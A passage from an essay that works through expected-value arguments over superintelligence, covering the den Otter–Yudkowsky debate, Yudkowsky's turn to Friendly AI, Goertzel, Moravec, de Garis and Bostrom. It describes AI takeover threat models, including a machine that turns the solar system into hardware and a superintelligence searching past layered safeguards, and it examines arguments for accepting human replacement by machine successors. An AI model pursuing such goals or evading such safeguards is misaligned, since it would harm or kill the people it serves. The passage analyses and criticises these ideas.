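| 20% | 50% | Never | Never |
| 50% | 80% | 40% | Never |

Den Otter wrote that it "always comes down to" the likelihood of war and the damage it would do. The top row shows that this is wrong if uploading has only a 1 per cent chance, because even guaranteed peace wouldn't make it the better plan. The bottom row uses his own upper figure of 50 per cent. With b at 10 per cent, uploading is then the better plan unless the risk of war over the twenty years reaches 80 per cent, or nearly 8 per cent a year. His case therefore needed a much higher estimate for uploading before a lower one for war could matter.

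The higher estimate was hard to defend. Den Otter feared AI because he thought a perfectly rational mind would see other minds as competitors and get rid of them. Yudkowsky pointed out that this reasoning applied equally to uploaded humans, including the other members of den Otter's group. Den Otter expected the uploads to be evenly matched and so to accept a compromise, which he thought humans could not reach with a superintelligence. But the uploads would stay evenly matched only if they all kept improving at the same speed, and den Otter admitted that it would eventually be "every upload for himself".

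In *Otter vs. Yudkowsky*, Yudkowsky (2000) reopened the discussion the following March. He now proposed a "Sysop Mind", an AI that would let people upload and upgrade themselves but stop them from harming each other. He gave it at least a 30 per cent chance of working, and gave any one person's upload at most a 0.1 per cent chance without it. Den Otter asked where the figures came from. Yudkowsky had reached the 0.1 per cent by assuming that only one member of a group of a thousand could win, and den Otter agreed that it followed if there could be only one. Yudkowsky admitted that he had pulled the 30 per cent "out of the air", though he was prepared to defend a range of 10 to 70 per cent. Even 10 per cent is a hundred times 0.1 per cent, so whether a group could share power mattered far more than the exact figure for AI.

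Neither Yudkowsky nor den Otter had much evidence about how likely war was. In response to the comparison with nuclear weapons, Yudkowsky said that they take years and great resources to build, that only two countries had enough of them to damage the planet, and that they don't copy themselves. He thought that, with advanced nanotechnology, one man in a laboratory could produce a complete arsenal within hours. In a separate exchange, Yudkowsky (1999) argued that every advance in technology had so far helped attackers more than defenders. These are reasons to doubt that we can learn much about nanotechnology from fifty years without a nuclear war, but they don't show that he was right to tell den Otter that a war was "damn near inevitable".

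### What a delay does to other risks

Den Otter joked in July that stopping Yudkowsky from writing an AI wouldn't be very hard. Yudkowsky agreed that one bullet would be enough, but said this would gain only a few years, because somebody else would write an AI. It would also end his work on enhancing human intelligence, which den Otter wanted. He compared the idea to steering a car by shooting out its tyres, and den Otter replied that this would at least slow the car down.

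Yudkowsky's main objection was that only AI would slow down. Nanotechnology would arrive on schedule, and the world would have to live with it for longer before anything could bring it under control. On his dates, an AI built in 2020 would end that period after five years, while waiting for uploading would stretch it to 25. He gave no yearly risk of a fatal war, but some invented rates illustrate the effect:

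| Yearly risk of a fatal war | Chance of surviving 5 years | Chance of surviving 25 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95% | 78% |
| 5% | 77% | 28% |
| 10% | 59% | 7% |

If other dangers carry a risk of 1 per cent a year, uploading would have to be only about 1.2 times as safe as AI to make up for the wait, compared with about eight times as safe if the risk is 10 per cent. Anyone who delays one technology therefore has to count the dangers that continue during the delay. The objection loses its force if the delay also postpones those dangers, or if they are small.

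Yudkowsky didn't think the delay itself, whether ten years or twenty, mattered much to either of them. Den Otter replied that an extra decade was better than nothing if death was the most likely outcome. Yudkowsky answered with a calculation. He assumed that humanity had existed for 50,000 years with an average population of 100 million, which makes five trillion years of human experience. Another decade for six billion people would add 60 billion years, or about 1 per cent, which he called a "minor fluctuation".

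The sum compares the decade with five trillion years that have already happened, which no decision about building an AI can change. For someone who expects to live another forty years, ten years are a quarter of the time left. Yudkowsky partly conceded this when he added that den Otter was doing the calculation only for den Otter.

The calculation also leaves out the years of life at stake. Suppose AI has a 10 per cent chance of giving you L more years of life and otherwise kills you at once. Waiting a decade gives you about ten more years, but the risk of war lowers your chance of the good outcome from 10 to 9 per cent. You gain 10 years and lose 0.01L, so waiting is better if L is less than 1,000. If the chance of a benevolent AI is only 1 per cent and war lowers it by the same proportion, waiting is better if L is less than 10,000. Den Otter's hope of living indefinitely weakens the case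 for waiting, but he was also very pessimistic about AI, which strengthens it.

If ten years of everyone's life are a minor fluctuation, they are also a poor reason to hurry. Yet a year later Yudkowsky cited 150,000 deaths a day as an argument against waiting. Those deaths matter so much in his argument because each one might deprive someone of an endless life, a loss the sum does not include.

### Two different goals

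Yudkowsky did this arithmetic on den Otter's behalf. He wrote in August that AI was humanity's best chance of survival, even on days when he put the odds of benevolence at 10 per cent, but that it wasn't his job to care whether humanity survived. He only needed to know whether he was "rationally opposed to the faction" that did care, and he thought he wasn't. He answered "Yep" when den Otter asked whether a "pure" Singularitarian was someone who wanted a Singularity as soon as possible at almost any cost.

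The two men could therefore have agreed on every probability and still have chosen differently. With a 30 per cent chance of building an AI in time and a 10 per cent chance that it is benevolent, den Otter has a 3 per cent chance of surviving. Yudkowsky has a 30 per cent chance of getting what he wanted, since he was content to let the superintelligence decide what should happen to people. He would also have accepted a Singularity that began with uploading. As he told den Otter, "my success counts as your failure but your success counts as my success." Accepting either route could only raise Yudkowsky's odds, but it would not help den Otter, who expected one of them to kill him.

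Den Otter defended survival as the prerequisite for everything else. Yudkowsky replied that a person who wants to maximise human pleasure might sensibly die for that goal, so survival is only a means to other goals, and not to all of them. That is right, but it doesn't support his further claim that wanting to live for its own sake is "insane". He appealed to Occam's razor, but it isn't clear why the principle of preferring the simplest explanation should apply to what people want.

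In March 2000, Yudkowsky argued that the right action was the same for selfish people and altruists. But den Otter wanted more for himself than survival. In January he had granted, for the sake of discussion, a 50 per cent chance that humans would survive the arrival of superintelligent AI. He put the chance of paradise at half that, because the machines might keep people alive but torture them or strand them in a simulation. He thought only an upload would be free. This preference narrows the advantage of AI first but does not necessarily reverse it. If he valued life at a machine's mercy one-fifth as much as life as an upload, a 10 per cent chance of it would be worth as much to him as a 2 per cent chance of uploading, which is still twice the chance of uploading that Yudkowsky gave him.

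## Yudkowsky's change of mind, and the replies of Goertzel and More

When Yudkowsky reopened his dispute with den Otter in March 2000, he still wanted a superintelligence as soon as possible. Less than three years later he decided that his plan would have killed everybody. Yudkowsky (2008) explained this change in a series of posts on the blog Overcoming Bias, later moved to the forum LessWrong. He warned that his memory was fallible and that he found his old writing too painful to reread, so his posts from the time are better evidence where they conflict with the 2008 account.

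### The premise that failed

Yudkowsky's doubts began with the case he had dismissed, in which nothing is valuable. According to *That Tiny Note of Discord* (2008), it occurred to him in 2000 that some people might want an AI not to kill them even if life was meaningless. One of them was probably Brian Atkins, who was funding the new Singularity Institute, where Yudkowsky worked. Such people would have a reason to back a rival project that respected their wishes, which contradicted Yudkowsky's belief that nobody could have a good reason to fight over the Singularity. He therefore set out to design a fallback morality for an AI that found none of its own.

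Yudkowsky thought of this as a small repair, but he now had to work out in detail how a program could have a morality, without relying on a superintelligence to know right from wrong. He published the result, *Creating Friendly AI*, in June 2001. "Friendly AI" was his name for machines that make plans in the real world and act in ways that benefit people and don't harm them. He wrote that success could do arbitrarily large good and failure arbitrarily large harm. In one of his examples, a machine trying to solve the Riemann Hypothesis, a famous mathematical problem, kills everyone by turning the whole solar system into computer hardware, though it has made no error of reasoning.

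Yudkowsky's plans hardly changed at first. In *Fighting a Rearguard Action Against the Truth* (2008), he recalled treating Friendly AI as a contingency plan, which let him admit a 10 per cent chance that he had been wrong about morality, then 20 per cent. He gave up on a huge open-source project but still meant to start coding as soon as the money arrived. He later thought that one large shock would have made him stop, but a series of small ones let him keep revising his reasons for hurrying. Yet a 20 per cent chance should have been enough to change his plans. If an undesigned superintelligence would be fatal in those cases, preventing that was worth up to a fifth of the value of success.

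Yudkowsky changed his mind in late 2002. By then he thought of an intelligence as an optimisation process, something that predicts the results of its actions and picks those that best serve its goal. That description doesn't specify the goal. A more intelligent machine is better at achieving its goal and, as Bostrom had told him in 1998, it may understand what humans mean by "right" without having it as a goal. In *No Universally Compelling Arguments*, Yudkowsky rejected the hope for a moral principle that nobody needs to program because every AI is bound to discover it.

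*The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth* (2008) traces Yudkowsky's mistake to his unstated assumption that an argument able to compel every possible mind would be the same thing as what people call right. He had also thought of meaninglessness as a value of zero, which seemed to drop out of the sum. But a comparison of expected values depends only on the differences between outcomes. The case of meaninglessness drops out only because all its outcomes are equally good, and it would still drop out if each were worth 100.

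Yudkowsky blamed his mistake on his standards of reasoning as well as his premises. In *My Best and Worst Mistake* (2008), he wrote that he had deliberately refused to define intelligence, because other researchers had picked poor definitions and then built programs to fit them. This allowed sloppy reasoning, since a claim about what any sufficiently intelligent mind would do is hard to refute when intelligence is undefined.

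In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* (2008), Yudkowsky wrote that he should have said he didn't know how to build a safe AI, and stopped. He wrote that he had believed the Singularity could not go wrong if humanity survived long enough to reach it. In 1998 he had accepted that a superintelligence might well kill everyone, but he didn't count that as the Singularity going wrong, because he was sure the superintelligence would be ethical.

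### What this does to the calculation

Let e again be the probability that a superintelligence pursues something worthless and kills us. Launching it is then worth (1 − e)V. Preparation can add at most eV, by removing the danger completely.

| Chance that an undesigned superintelligence is fatal (e) | Value of launching now | Most that preparation can add | Launching beats refusing forever if |
|---|---|---|---|
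| 5% | 0.95V | 0.05V | V > 1.05S |
| 50% | 0.50V | 0.50V | V > 2S |
| 99% | 0.01V | 0.99V | V > 100S |

The young Yudkowsky was near the top of this table, where preparation can add little. After 2002 he was near the bottom. A gamble with a low probability of success can still be worth taking if V is large enough, but the low probability weakens the case for hurrying, since preparation could now be worth up to 99 times as much as launching at once, however large V is.

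Giving up the old premise does not put e at 99 per cent, because a superintelligence that need not be moral might still turn out well quite often. Yudkowsky was also pessimistic because he thought that the goals people could live with are a tiny fraction of all the goals a mind could have. When developers told him he couldn't know that their designs would fail, he compared them to people who ask how he can be sure they won't win the lottery. That comparison is fair if the developers know no more about how to give a machine such goals than a lottery player knows about the winning numbers. But developers don't pick goals at random, and e depends on how much their efforts to steer the machine improve the odds.

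In the comments on the post, the AI researcher Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, objected to working out Friendliness first. He expected this to take longer than building the first powerful AI, so a cautious project would probably lose the race. He also thought that people who worked on safety without a concrete design would miss important things. Another reader replied that speed was pointless unless the plan led to a good outcome.

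Both positions fit into one formula. Suppose a project that hurries has a success probability of p, and one that prepares has a higher one, q, but also a chance z that a rival finishes first. If the rival's AI has a success probability of r, preparing is better when

(1 − z)q + zr > p.

Suppose q is 50 per cent and z is 90 per cent. If p is 1 per cent and the rival is certain to fail, preparing gives a 5 per cent chance of success, five times as much as hurrying. If p is 30 per cent and r is 10 per cent, preparing gives only 14 per cent, so hurrying is better. But if the rival's AI would be as safe as the project's own rushed one, preparing is better however likely the project is to lose. Legg's point is therefore a reason to hurry only for developers who think their own rushed machine would be considerably safer than a rival's. A nanotechnological war that kills everyone has the same effect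 on the calculation as a rival who is certain to fail, so Yudkowsky's old deadline was no longer a good reason to hurry either.

Yudkowsky himself drew a stricter rule, not to proceed until he knew positively that the ground was safe. Taken literally, this would forbid launching when the risk is 1 per cent, which was the best time to launch in Binder's example.

### Goertzel and the "Scary Idea"

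Ben Goertzel was trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine that can think and learn across as wide a range of problems as people can. He advised the Singularity Institute and had praised *Creating Friendly AI* as the most intelligent writing on AI he had read in years. After some of the institute's supporters attacked his project in comments on his blog, he replied in October 2010 with *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)*. In the copy republished by the think tank IEET, he defines the Scary Idea as the claim that anyone who succeeds in building advanced AGI is "highly likely to cause an involuntary end to the human race."

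Goertzel had found no clear argument for this claim, so he put one together himself, which is quoted in a LessWrong post headed *Ben Goertzel* (2010). On this argument, if someone builds an advanced AGI without a provably Friendly design, it will probably improve itself very quickly to a superhuman level. The resulting mind will then probably not fit human values well enough to keep people around, because the great majority of possible minds don't. Goertzel thought the conclusion made sense if one accepted the premises, but he didn't accept them. He agreed that AGI was a potential existential risk, but objected that showing a disaster to be possible is very different from showing it to be likely.

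He was right. If two steps are each 70 per cent likely, the conclusion is 49 per cent likely, so a "highly likely" conclusion requires both steps to be close to certain. But if each step is 30 per cent likely, there is still a 9 per cent chance that everyone dies.

On LessWrong, one reader answered Goertzel with an expected-value calculation that assigned 0 to stopping in order to work on safety, 1 to continuing if all went well, and minus one million to the end of humanity. With a 1 per cent chance of disaster, continuing is worth about −9,999. Even if the Scary Idea has only a 1 per cent chance of being right, and disaster only a 1 per cent chance of following if it is, continuing is worth about −99. On these figures, Goertzel should stop even though he thinks a disaster very unlikely.

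The reader was right that an unlikely danger can still decide the matter, which is why people insure their houses against fire. But the conclusion depends on assuming that losing everything is a million times worse than success is good. That puts the break-even risk at about one in a million, and hardly anyone who wants to build AGI values success so little. For someone who thinks success is ten times as valuable as the present civilisation, a 1 per cent risk is no reason to give up AGI permanently.

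Research that lowers the risk can be a reason to wait. If it would cut the risk from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent, and the background risk of extinction is 0.1 per cent a year, the improvement is worth a delay of about nine years on the impersonal view. On the person-affecting view it is worth only about one year, because nearly 0.8 per cent of the people now alive die each year. Both figures assume that the research works, and Legg's doubt about studying safety without a concrete design applies here too.

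Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), founders of the AI company Mechanize, made a complaint similar to Goertzel's about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. They thought a book with that title should be full of evidence. This is reasonable, because the title leaves no room for doubt. The case for delay is easier to make, since it requires only that the improvement in the odds outweigh what is lost by waiting.

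### Now, later or never

Yudkowsky still wants superintelligence eventually, as does Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (the Singularity Institute's current name). In *But what about the benefits of smarter-than-human AI?*, an online supplement to their book, they write that it would be a great tragedy if humanity never created smarter minds. They call "now or never" a false dichotomy and see the choice as one between rushing ahead, which would kill everyone, and taking the time to do the job properly.

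Leaving out the third option, waiting, can reverse the result. Suppose a good singularity is worth 1,000S and rushing has a 1 per cent chance of success. Rushing is then worth 10S, much more than refusing forever. But if humanity could wait until the chance of success was 50 per cent, with a 20 per cent risk of destroying itself in the meantime, waiting would be worth 0.8 × 0.5 × 1,000S, or 400S.

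Max More, a philosopher who helped found the extropian movement, gives more weight to what is lost by waiting. Under the precautionary principle, people hold back a new technology until they have good evidence that it is safe. In the mid-2000s More proposed an alternative, the proactionary principle, under which they would count the opportunities lost through a restriction as fully as the harms it prevents. *AI and Human Change*, the announcement of a 2026 discussion he took part in, sums up his principle as progress guided by informed risk-taking. According to Mindplex's report on the recording, he argued there that everyone now alive is dying of ageing and that AGI could help prevent it.

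More calls this an existential cost. It doesn't meet Bostrom's definition, since humanity would survive through its children, but on the person-affecting view the death of everyone now alive is as bad as extinction. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that people would die during a delay, but that superintelligence "kills exactly the same people." Launching now saves the 620 million people who would die in the next ten years only if it succeeds. If the chance of success is 50 per cent, a ten-year wait loses 310 million lives in expectation, but if the chance is 1 per cent it loses only 6.2 million. The wait also changes the odds for the 7.4 billion who will still be alive. Each percentage point it adds to the chance of success saves 74 million of them in expectation. To make up for the lives lost, the wait must add slightly more than four points in the first case, while one point is more than enough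 in the second.

The harm done by caution also depends on what else might cure ageing. In *The rise of AI*, a reply to More's article *Existential Risk vs. Existential Opportunity*, Wood (2023) objected to the implication that humanity can only stop advanced AI or hurry to get its benefits. A comment on the LessWrong post *Bostrom Goes Unheard* argues that AI could solve most other existential risks but so could safer measures such as space colonies, and that only the additional gain from AI should therefore count in its favour. The same reasoning applies to ageing. If superintelligence would end it in ten years and ordinary medicine in forty, doing without superintelligence would mean thirty more years of deaths. At the present rate that is about 1.9 billion people, far fewer than everyone alive.

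Yudkowsky and Soares suggest medical research, AI systems built for narrow tasks, and preserving the brains of the dead until medicine can revive them. Nobody has revived a preserved brain. For a dying person, preservation is better than a superintelligence launched now only if the chance of eventual revival is greater than p. That is easy to believe if p is close to zero and very hard to believe if p is 50 per cent. They also object that nobody has asked the sick or their families whether they consent to the gamble. This objection doesn't depend on the odds, but nobody has asked the dying whether they consent to a delay either.

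In the 2026 discussion, More and Yudkowsky met online with two other veterans of the Extropians list, Anders Sandberg and Natasha Vita-More. According to Mindplex, Yudkowsky now considers Friendly AI a failed project, because developers build systems whose inner workings they can't inspect. He proposed a treaty under which the United States and China would be prepared to bomb data centres in countries that broke it. Other participants preferred several layers of imperfect safeguards. Three layers that each stop nine failures in ten would let through only one in a thousand if they failed independently, but a superintelligence might search for and find a way through all of them.

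Stellar Moments' *Four Thinkers, One Question* (2026), an unsigned summary and so a weaker source, adds More's objection that only an authoritarian world government could keep AI from being built. If such a government lasted forever, it could be an existential disaster too. In the example above, where waiting raises the chance of success from 1 to 50 per cent, rushing would be better only if the risk of losing everything during the wait exceeded 98 per cent. If rushing had a 30 per cent chance of success, the threshold would be 40 per cent. More also saw no reason why many AIs with different training should all turn against people. Yudkowsky answered that a machine with a thousand goals is no safer than a machine with one if none of the goals is friendly to us. He thought the two sides differed in their predictions, not their values.

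By the same account, Yudkowsky has some hope for uploading. He imagined a hundred extremely cautious uploaded people who alter one of themselves, check the result, and so work their way towards superintelligence. In 1999 he had discouraged den Otter from pursuing uploading because he thought AI had far better odds, but that reason no longer holds if AI's odds are close to zero.

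## Counting posthuman successors as a gain

More and Yudkowsky disagreed about the odds, but both hoped that people would survive the arrival of superintelligence. Other writers think the end of humanity could be acceptable, or even no loss, if greater minds succeed us. These successors might be machines we build or people who have altered themselves beyond recognition. Yudkowsky himself accepted human extinction on similar grounds in 1998.

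### How the sum changes

Someone who values posthuman successors counts some futures without people as successes rather than failures. Suppose that permanently refusing a singularity is worth S, and that an attempt has three possible outcomes, the best of which is worth 4S.

| Outcome | Probability | Value if successors count fully | Value if they count for nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| People and successors both flourish | 20% | 4S | 4S |
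| Only successors flourish | 50% | 4S | 0 |
| Nothing survives | 30% | 0 | 0 |
| Expected value of the attempt | | 2.8S | 0.8S |

Two people can agree on the probability of every outcome, and share a break-even risk of 75 per cent, but reach opposite decisions because they value successors differently. A person who values successors fully puts the chance of failure at 30 per cent and should go ahead. A person who gives them no value also counts replacement by successors as failure, which raises the chance to 80 per cent, and should refuse.

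A little regard for successors is enough to change the second person's answer. If a future with successors alone is worth a fraction k of the best outcome, the attempt is worth 0.8S + 2kS, which is more than S once k is above 10 per cent.

The two would still disagree about safety research. Suppose some research would shift 20 percentage points of probability from "only successors flourish" to "both flourish". Someone who gives successors no value would value that shift at 0.8S, enough to make the attempt worthwhile. Someone who values them fully would see no gain, because they consider the two outcomes equally good. That person would support only research that makes it less likely that nothing survives, or more likely that the successors are worth having.

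### Moravec's mind children

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, thought of intelligent machines as humanity's offspring. In *Mind Children* (1988), he predicted a world in which the human race has been "usurped by its own artificial progeny", but he denied that this would be oblivion. People pass on culture as well as genes, and they store more and more of that culture in libraries and computers. Culture still needs humans to keep it going, but Moravec argued that once machines can maintain, copy and improve themselves, they will pass it from one generation to the next without us. He also pointed out that our genes usually survive in our relatives, while much of what a mind has learned dies with it. Machines might be the better heirs for someone who cares more about culture than genes.

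In a 1995 *Wired* interview, recorded in the Elon/Pew Predictions Database, Moravec proposed that we build "robot children" suited to new conditions. Parents expect their children to outlive them and often hope they will do better. If the comparison holds, a world that machines inherit is no more a catastrophe than one our grandchildren inherit.

The comparison to children depends on what the machines are like. In *Robot* (1999), Moravec called them children of our minds because he expected them to grow from us, learn our skills and share our goals and values. A machine that killed everyone in pursuit of something worthless would also have grown from us, but it would not share our goals and values.

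Moravec (1994), in *Robots Inherit Human Minds*, described the succession as beginning peacefully, with a long retirement in which robot companies do all the work and their taxes pay everybody a pension. Only humans can vote, and the companies' software contains laws that make them trustworthy. Anyone who wants to grow beyond human limits must give up their legal standing as a human, including the right to live on Earth, and move into space. Moravec called these emigrants "Exes", and used the same name for robot companies in space whose parent firms have failed. In an interview with Dike Blair, he said he saw no alternative to retirement and that the trick was to handle it gracefully.

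This scenario starts in the first row of the table, with people and successors both flourishing, but it might not stay there. Moravec expected the built-in laws to matter less as the Exes redesigned themselves out of reach of human voters, and he thought the companies on Earth might have to provide a planetary defence. Finney (1997) wrote in *Artilects and Cosmists vs Terrans*, a post to the Extropians list, that Moravec suggested the stability would be temporary. The Futurist (1999) reported Moravec's remark that people might end up like animals in a nature preserve, or as pets.

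Moravec expected the Exes to remain decent because a good reputation is valuable to long-lived beings who deal with one another repeatedly. That gives them a reason to treat useful partners well, but humans may have nothing the Exes want. He also thought that an Ex that failed to keep up would probably be eaten by its neighbours, and that natural selection would determine which principles lasted. If so, the Exes would keep our values only as long as those values helped them compete, and we would have less reason to call them our children the longer the competition went on.

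### De Garis's trillion trillion trillion people

Hugo de Garis, who designed artificial brains at a laboratory in Brussels, called machines of godlike intelligence "artilects", short for artificial intellects. He expected humanity to divide into Cosmists, who want to build artilects, and Terrans, who fear that artilects would exterminate us as pests. He thought the dispute would end in a war that killed billions of people late this century.

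In *Building Gods or Building Our Potential Exterminators?* (2001), de Garis said he was both a Cosmist and a Terran. But he thought it would be a greater tragedy if artilects were never built than if they wiped out the human species, because one artilect would be "worth" (his quotation marks) a trillion trillion trillion human beings. He admitted that this view was monstrous in human terms.

De Garis didn't explain how he arrived at this figure, but it matches a comparison of processing speeds in a later paper, *The Artilect War*, which summarizes his 2005 book of the same name. There he multiplied the brain's 10^11 neurons by 10^4 connections each and 10 bits per second per connection, which gives 10^16 bits per second. He thought an asteroid-sized artilect could manage 10^52, or 10^36 times as many. The 2001 essay gives a ratio of 10^39, though its own assumptions (10^36 atoms, each switching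 10^15 times a second) lead to 10^35.

With numbers this large, a factor of ten thousand hardly matters. If one artilect is worth 10^36 people, then trading all 8 billion of us for a chance of creating one has a positive expected value if the chance exceeds about one in 10^26. Including the 10^16 people that Bostrom estimates could still live on Earth raises the threshold only to one in 10^20.

The argument is weakest where it infers worth from processing speed. De Garis wrote in the same paper that the best supercomputers were already close to the brain's processing rate, though far from intelligent by human standards. By his measure, each of them would be worth nearly as much as a person, yet hardly anyone would let a person die to save one. Adding intelligence to the measure doesn't fix it, since we don't think a person who is twice as clever is twice as worth saving. An artilect might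 still matter more than a human if it had far more experiences, or far better ones, but we can't tell from its processing speed whether it has any.

De Garis's Terrans also compare numbers of deaths, and would rather kill a few million Cosmists than risk billions of lives. If killing 5 million people would prevent artilects from being built, it would save lives in expectation whenever the chance of artilects exterminating humanity was above one in 1,600. But De Garis expected the Cosmists to anticipate the attack and fight back, starting the war he feared, so this calculation leaves out most of the deaths.

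At the end of his talks, he asked audiences whether humanity should build artilects despite the risk that they might wipe us out. Usually between 40 and 60 per cent voted in favour. The question didn't say how likely that outcome was, so some of those who voted yes may have thought the risk was small, and the votes don't show how many would have accepted being replaced.

### Goertzel on joy, growth and choice

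Goertzel, who later rejected the "Scary Idea", looked for a standard for judging a future that might not contain people. In *Encouraging a Positive Transcension* (2004), he used "Transcension" to mean any fundamental change, fast or slow, that technology makes to the nature of life and mind.

Goertzel started with the goal of maximising happiness but found it inadequate because the best universe might then be a single endless wave of pleasure with no thought in it. He added growth, meaning an increase in the amount and complexity of patterns in the universe. But following the resulting principle, Joyous Growth, would probably not preserve humans, since other minds could make better use of our matter and energy. It would also permit painlessly destroying unhappy minds and replacing them with better ones. Goertzel therefore added choice as a third value and called the result Voluntary Joyous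 Growth.

Choice protects people only if it carries enough weight in the sum. Goertzel said it was not an absolute commandment, and that when two beings want incompatible things, the one whose choice leads to more happiness and growth should prevail. Suppose that respecting humanity's wish to keep the Earth is worth 100 units, and that converting the planet into machine minds would add 60 units of happiness and growth. Humanity would keep the Earth, but would lose it if the machines later learned to get 200 units out of the same matter. Gains in happiness and growth could outweigh any fixed value placed on choice in this way. Goertzel considered putting choice first, but he disliked the thought that minds might then shut themselves away in private video games forever.

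He thought that leaving behind a universe of joy, growth and choice was "a lot more important" than whether the human race continued for millions of years, though he did not say how much successors were worth relative to humans. He also saw some beauty in what he called the "Tao of Speciecide", in which a species recognises that its time has come and gracefully ends itself. He said he was being intentionally outrageous, that he had a strong bias in favour of humanity's survival, and that he would never act against his own species.

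His practical advice was more cautious. He wanted researchers to experiment with AI systems below the human level before anyone decided whether to let one improve itself without limit. If the results looked too frightening, he favoured a stable AI guardian that would stop people from building dangerous technology. He hoped to test his hunch that a general principle such as joy, growth and choice is more likely to survive an AI's repeated rewriting of itself than a specific rule such as "Don't kill humans". If he was right, a world without humans could satisfy the values that are easiest to pass on.

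### Later defenders

The idea still has supporters among people who work on AI. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (training a machine by trial and error), argued in a 2023 talk that people should prepare for AI to succeed humanity and not fear it. The writer Daniel Faggella calls for a "worthy successor", a mind so capable and morally valuable that we would gladly let it decide the future in our place. Moravec used the phrase "worthy successor" in 1994.

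Spinney (2026) reports in *Are ‘mind children’ the future of reproduction?* that the host of a dinner for AI workers in Silicon Valley told his guests they belonged to the last generation that would need to think about having children biologically. This account is an unnamed guest's paraphrase, so it is weak evidence of what the host believed and no evidence of how many people agree with him. He was also talking about uploading. Someone who expects to live on as an upload is hoping, or thinks they are hoping, for the outcome in the first row of the table, and hasn't accepted being replaced.

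### Whether successors would feel anything

If only experiences have value, a galaxy full of brilliant machines that experience nothing would be worthless. Moravec believed that robots' internal models of the world were the beginnings of awareness, and that this awareness would develop into consciousness like ours. De Garis (2001), in a draft of *The Artilect War*, accepted that consciousness might require more than computing power. But he argued that since nature assembles conscious beings out of ordinary molecules, science could do the same by copying nature closely enough.

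That is a good reason to think conscious machines are possible, but not that our successors will be conscious. De Garis expected companies and armies to drive the development of artificial brains, and buyers would be paying for useful behaviour whether or not the machines experienced anything.

In the example above, let r be the chance that successors who replace us have good lives, and suppose that otherwise they feel nothing. The attempt is worth 0.8S + 2rS, so it is worth making only if r is above 10 per cent. The larger the value of success, the smaller r can be, so doubts about machine consciousness won't dissuade someone from the attempt if they think the stakes are enormous.

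Conscious successors might also be miserable. Moravec, for example, imagines Exes that eat one another and carry parasites. If the bad lives would be as bad as the good ones are good, r has to be above 55 per cent.

### Who gains

Extinction might be bad because people die, perhaps in pain, and because nobody is left afterwards to be happy, make music or do science. Some philosophers count only the deaths. They think it wouldn't be bad if everyone freely decided not to have children, so successors would have no later loss to make up for. Others think the empty future is a further loss, and often a far greater one. Successors could make up for some or all of it, though they couldn't undo the deaths. A few philosophers think a world without people would be better, even without successors, because of how much we suffer or how much damage we do. Most of them still condemn killing anyone to bring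 it about.

On the person-affecting view, a future with only successors is worth nothing, because nobody now alive would be there to benefit. A defender of succession therefore needs something like the impersonal view. The word "humanity" can obscure this disagreement. Bostrom's 2002 definition of existential risk refers to "Earth-originating intelligent life", which could include machines. Two people might both say they want to prevent existential disasters, even though one of them would be content with a future without humans.

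Moravec counts machine successors as a gain because they descend from us and carry on what we began, while de Garis counts them because their minds have worth, whoever built them. If worth is what matters, alien minds would count as much as ours. Goertzel thought it possible that a Transcension would bring us into a realm that many other minds already occupy. In that case, humanity's failure to produce successors would be a much smaller loss to the universe than de Garis feared.

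### Being replaced without consent

De Garis expected his Terrans to call the Cosmists supremely selfish for risking other people's lives along with their own. The complaint is stronger against accepting human replacement than against an ordinary gamble on the singularity. Bostrom's heart patient may die during the operation but stands to benefit if it works, whereas people replaced by successors gain nothing even if the plan succeeds.

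De Garis himself seems not to have fully believed his 10^36 figure, since someone who did would not have risked humanity stopping artilects. He wrote that a true Cosmist would keep quiet and get on with the work, but that he was raising the alarm because humanity should have the chance to stop them if it chose to.

Goertzel would have liked to promise that anyone who wished could go on living on Earth as they do now, but he doubted anybody could guarantee it. That left three options: lie about the guarantee, persuade people that the rewards were worth the risk, or launch against most people's will. He chose persuasion and hoped education would win over a majority. But a majority can't consent on behalf of the rest when the rest will die too. Waiting for everyone to agree would give each person a veto, and people who are dying now could object.

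Defenders can rightly reply that no generation asks its elders for permission to take over. But children don't kill their parents in order to inherit, so the reply works much better for a gradual succession, in which people live out their lives, some choose to change themselves, and others choose not to have children. There would then be little to object to on grounds of consent, apart from any influence the machines had on those choices.

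If a gradual succession took a century, a background extinction risk of 0.1 per cent a year would reduce the chance of getting any successors by about a tenth. Someone who treats the lack of consent as one harm to weigh among others will rush if a tenth of the successors' value outweighs that harm, as it always does with de Garis's figures. But people who think it is simply wrong to replace others against their will would wait, however valuable the successors.

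### What people care about in particular

A reader of Goertzel's draft told him he had left out the value of preserving what already exists. Goertzel named this value "Nostalgia" and said it wasn't very important to him. He loved music, mathematics, families and rock bands, but he thought they mattered most for the joy, growth and freedom they expressed, which other beings could express too.

Parents who reasoned like this about their own child would agree to swap the child for a happier and more gifted one. Almost no parents would do so, because they love that child and not just the child's good qualities. People can be attached to a language, a place or their own species in the same way, in which case a better replacement doesn't make up for the loss. Moravec also relies on this kind of attachment when he asks us to care about the machines because they are ours.

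Goertzel's better reply was that growth and preservation conflict only in a "full" universe, where all matter is already part of something that somebody treasures. The universe is very large, and the Earth has about three-millionths of the mass of the Sun. Successors with a whole galaxy to use would give up almost nothing by leaving us our planet. So even a person who fully values those successors has no reason to want humanity gone, and anyone who also cares a little about people should prefer that both survive. This argument doesn't settle how much delay or risk that person would accept to make sure of it. Goertzel also said that if the universe filled up, he would choose growth.

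## Bostrom's "Astronomical Waste": safety before speed, with an exception

In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), Bostrom considered how long we should delay filling the galaxy with happy minds in order to make that outcome more likely. He calculated that every second of delay prevents more lives than humans have lived so far. He still argued that a utilitarian, someone who wants the greatest total well-being, should accept millions of years of delay for a small gain in safety. He reached a different conclusion for people who care mainly about those now alive.

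The waste in the title is unused starlight. Stars burn their fuel whether or not anyone uses it, so the energy they give off before people settle space can never support anybody. According to *Astronomical waste*, a topic page on the Effective Altruism Forum, Bostrom meant the loss from delay, but later writers often use the phrase for the loss from extinction.

### Lives lost per second

Bostrom started with the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that contains our own, and took it to have about 10^13 stars. He used an estimate that a planet-sized computer running on one star's energy could perform 10^42 operations per second, and put the processing power of a human brain at about 10^17. The number of minds that the supercluster could run at once is then

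10^13 × 10^42 ÷ 10^17 = 10^38.

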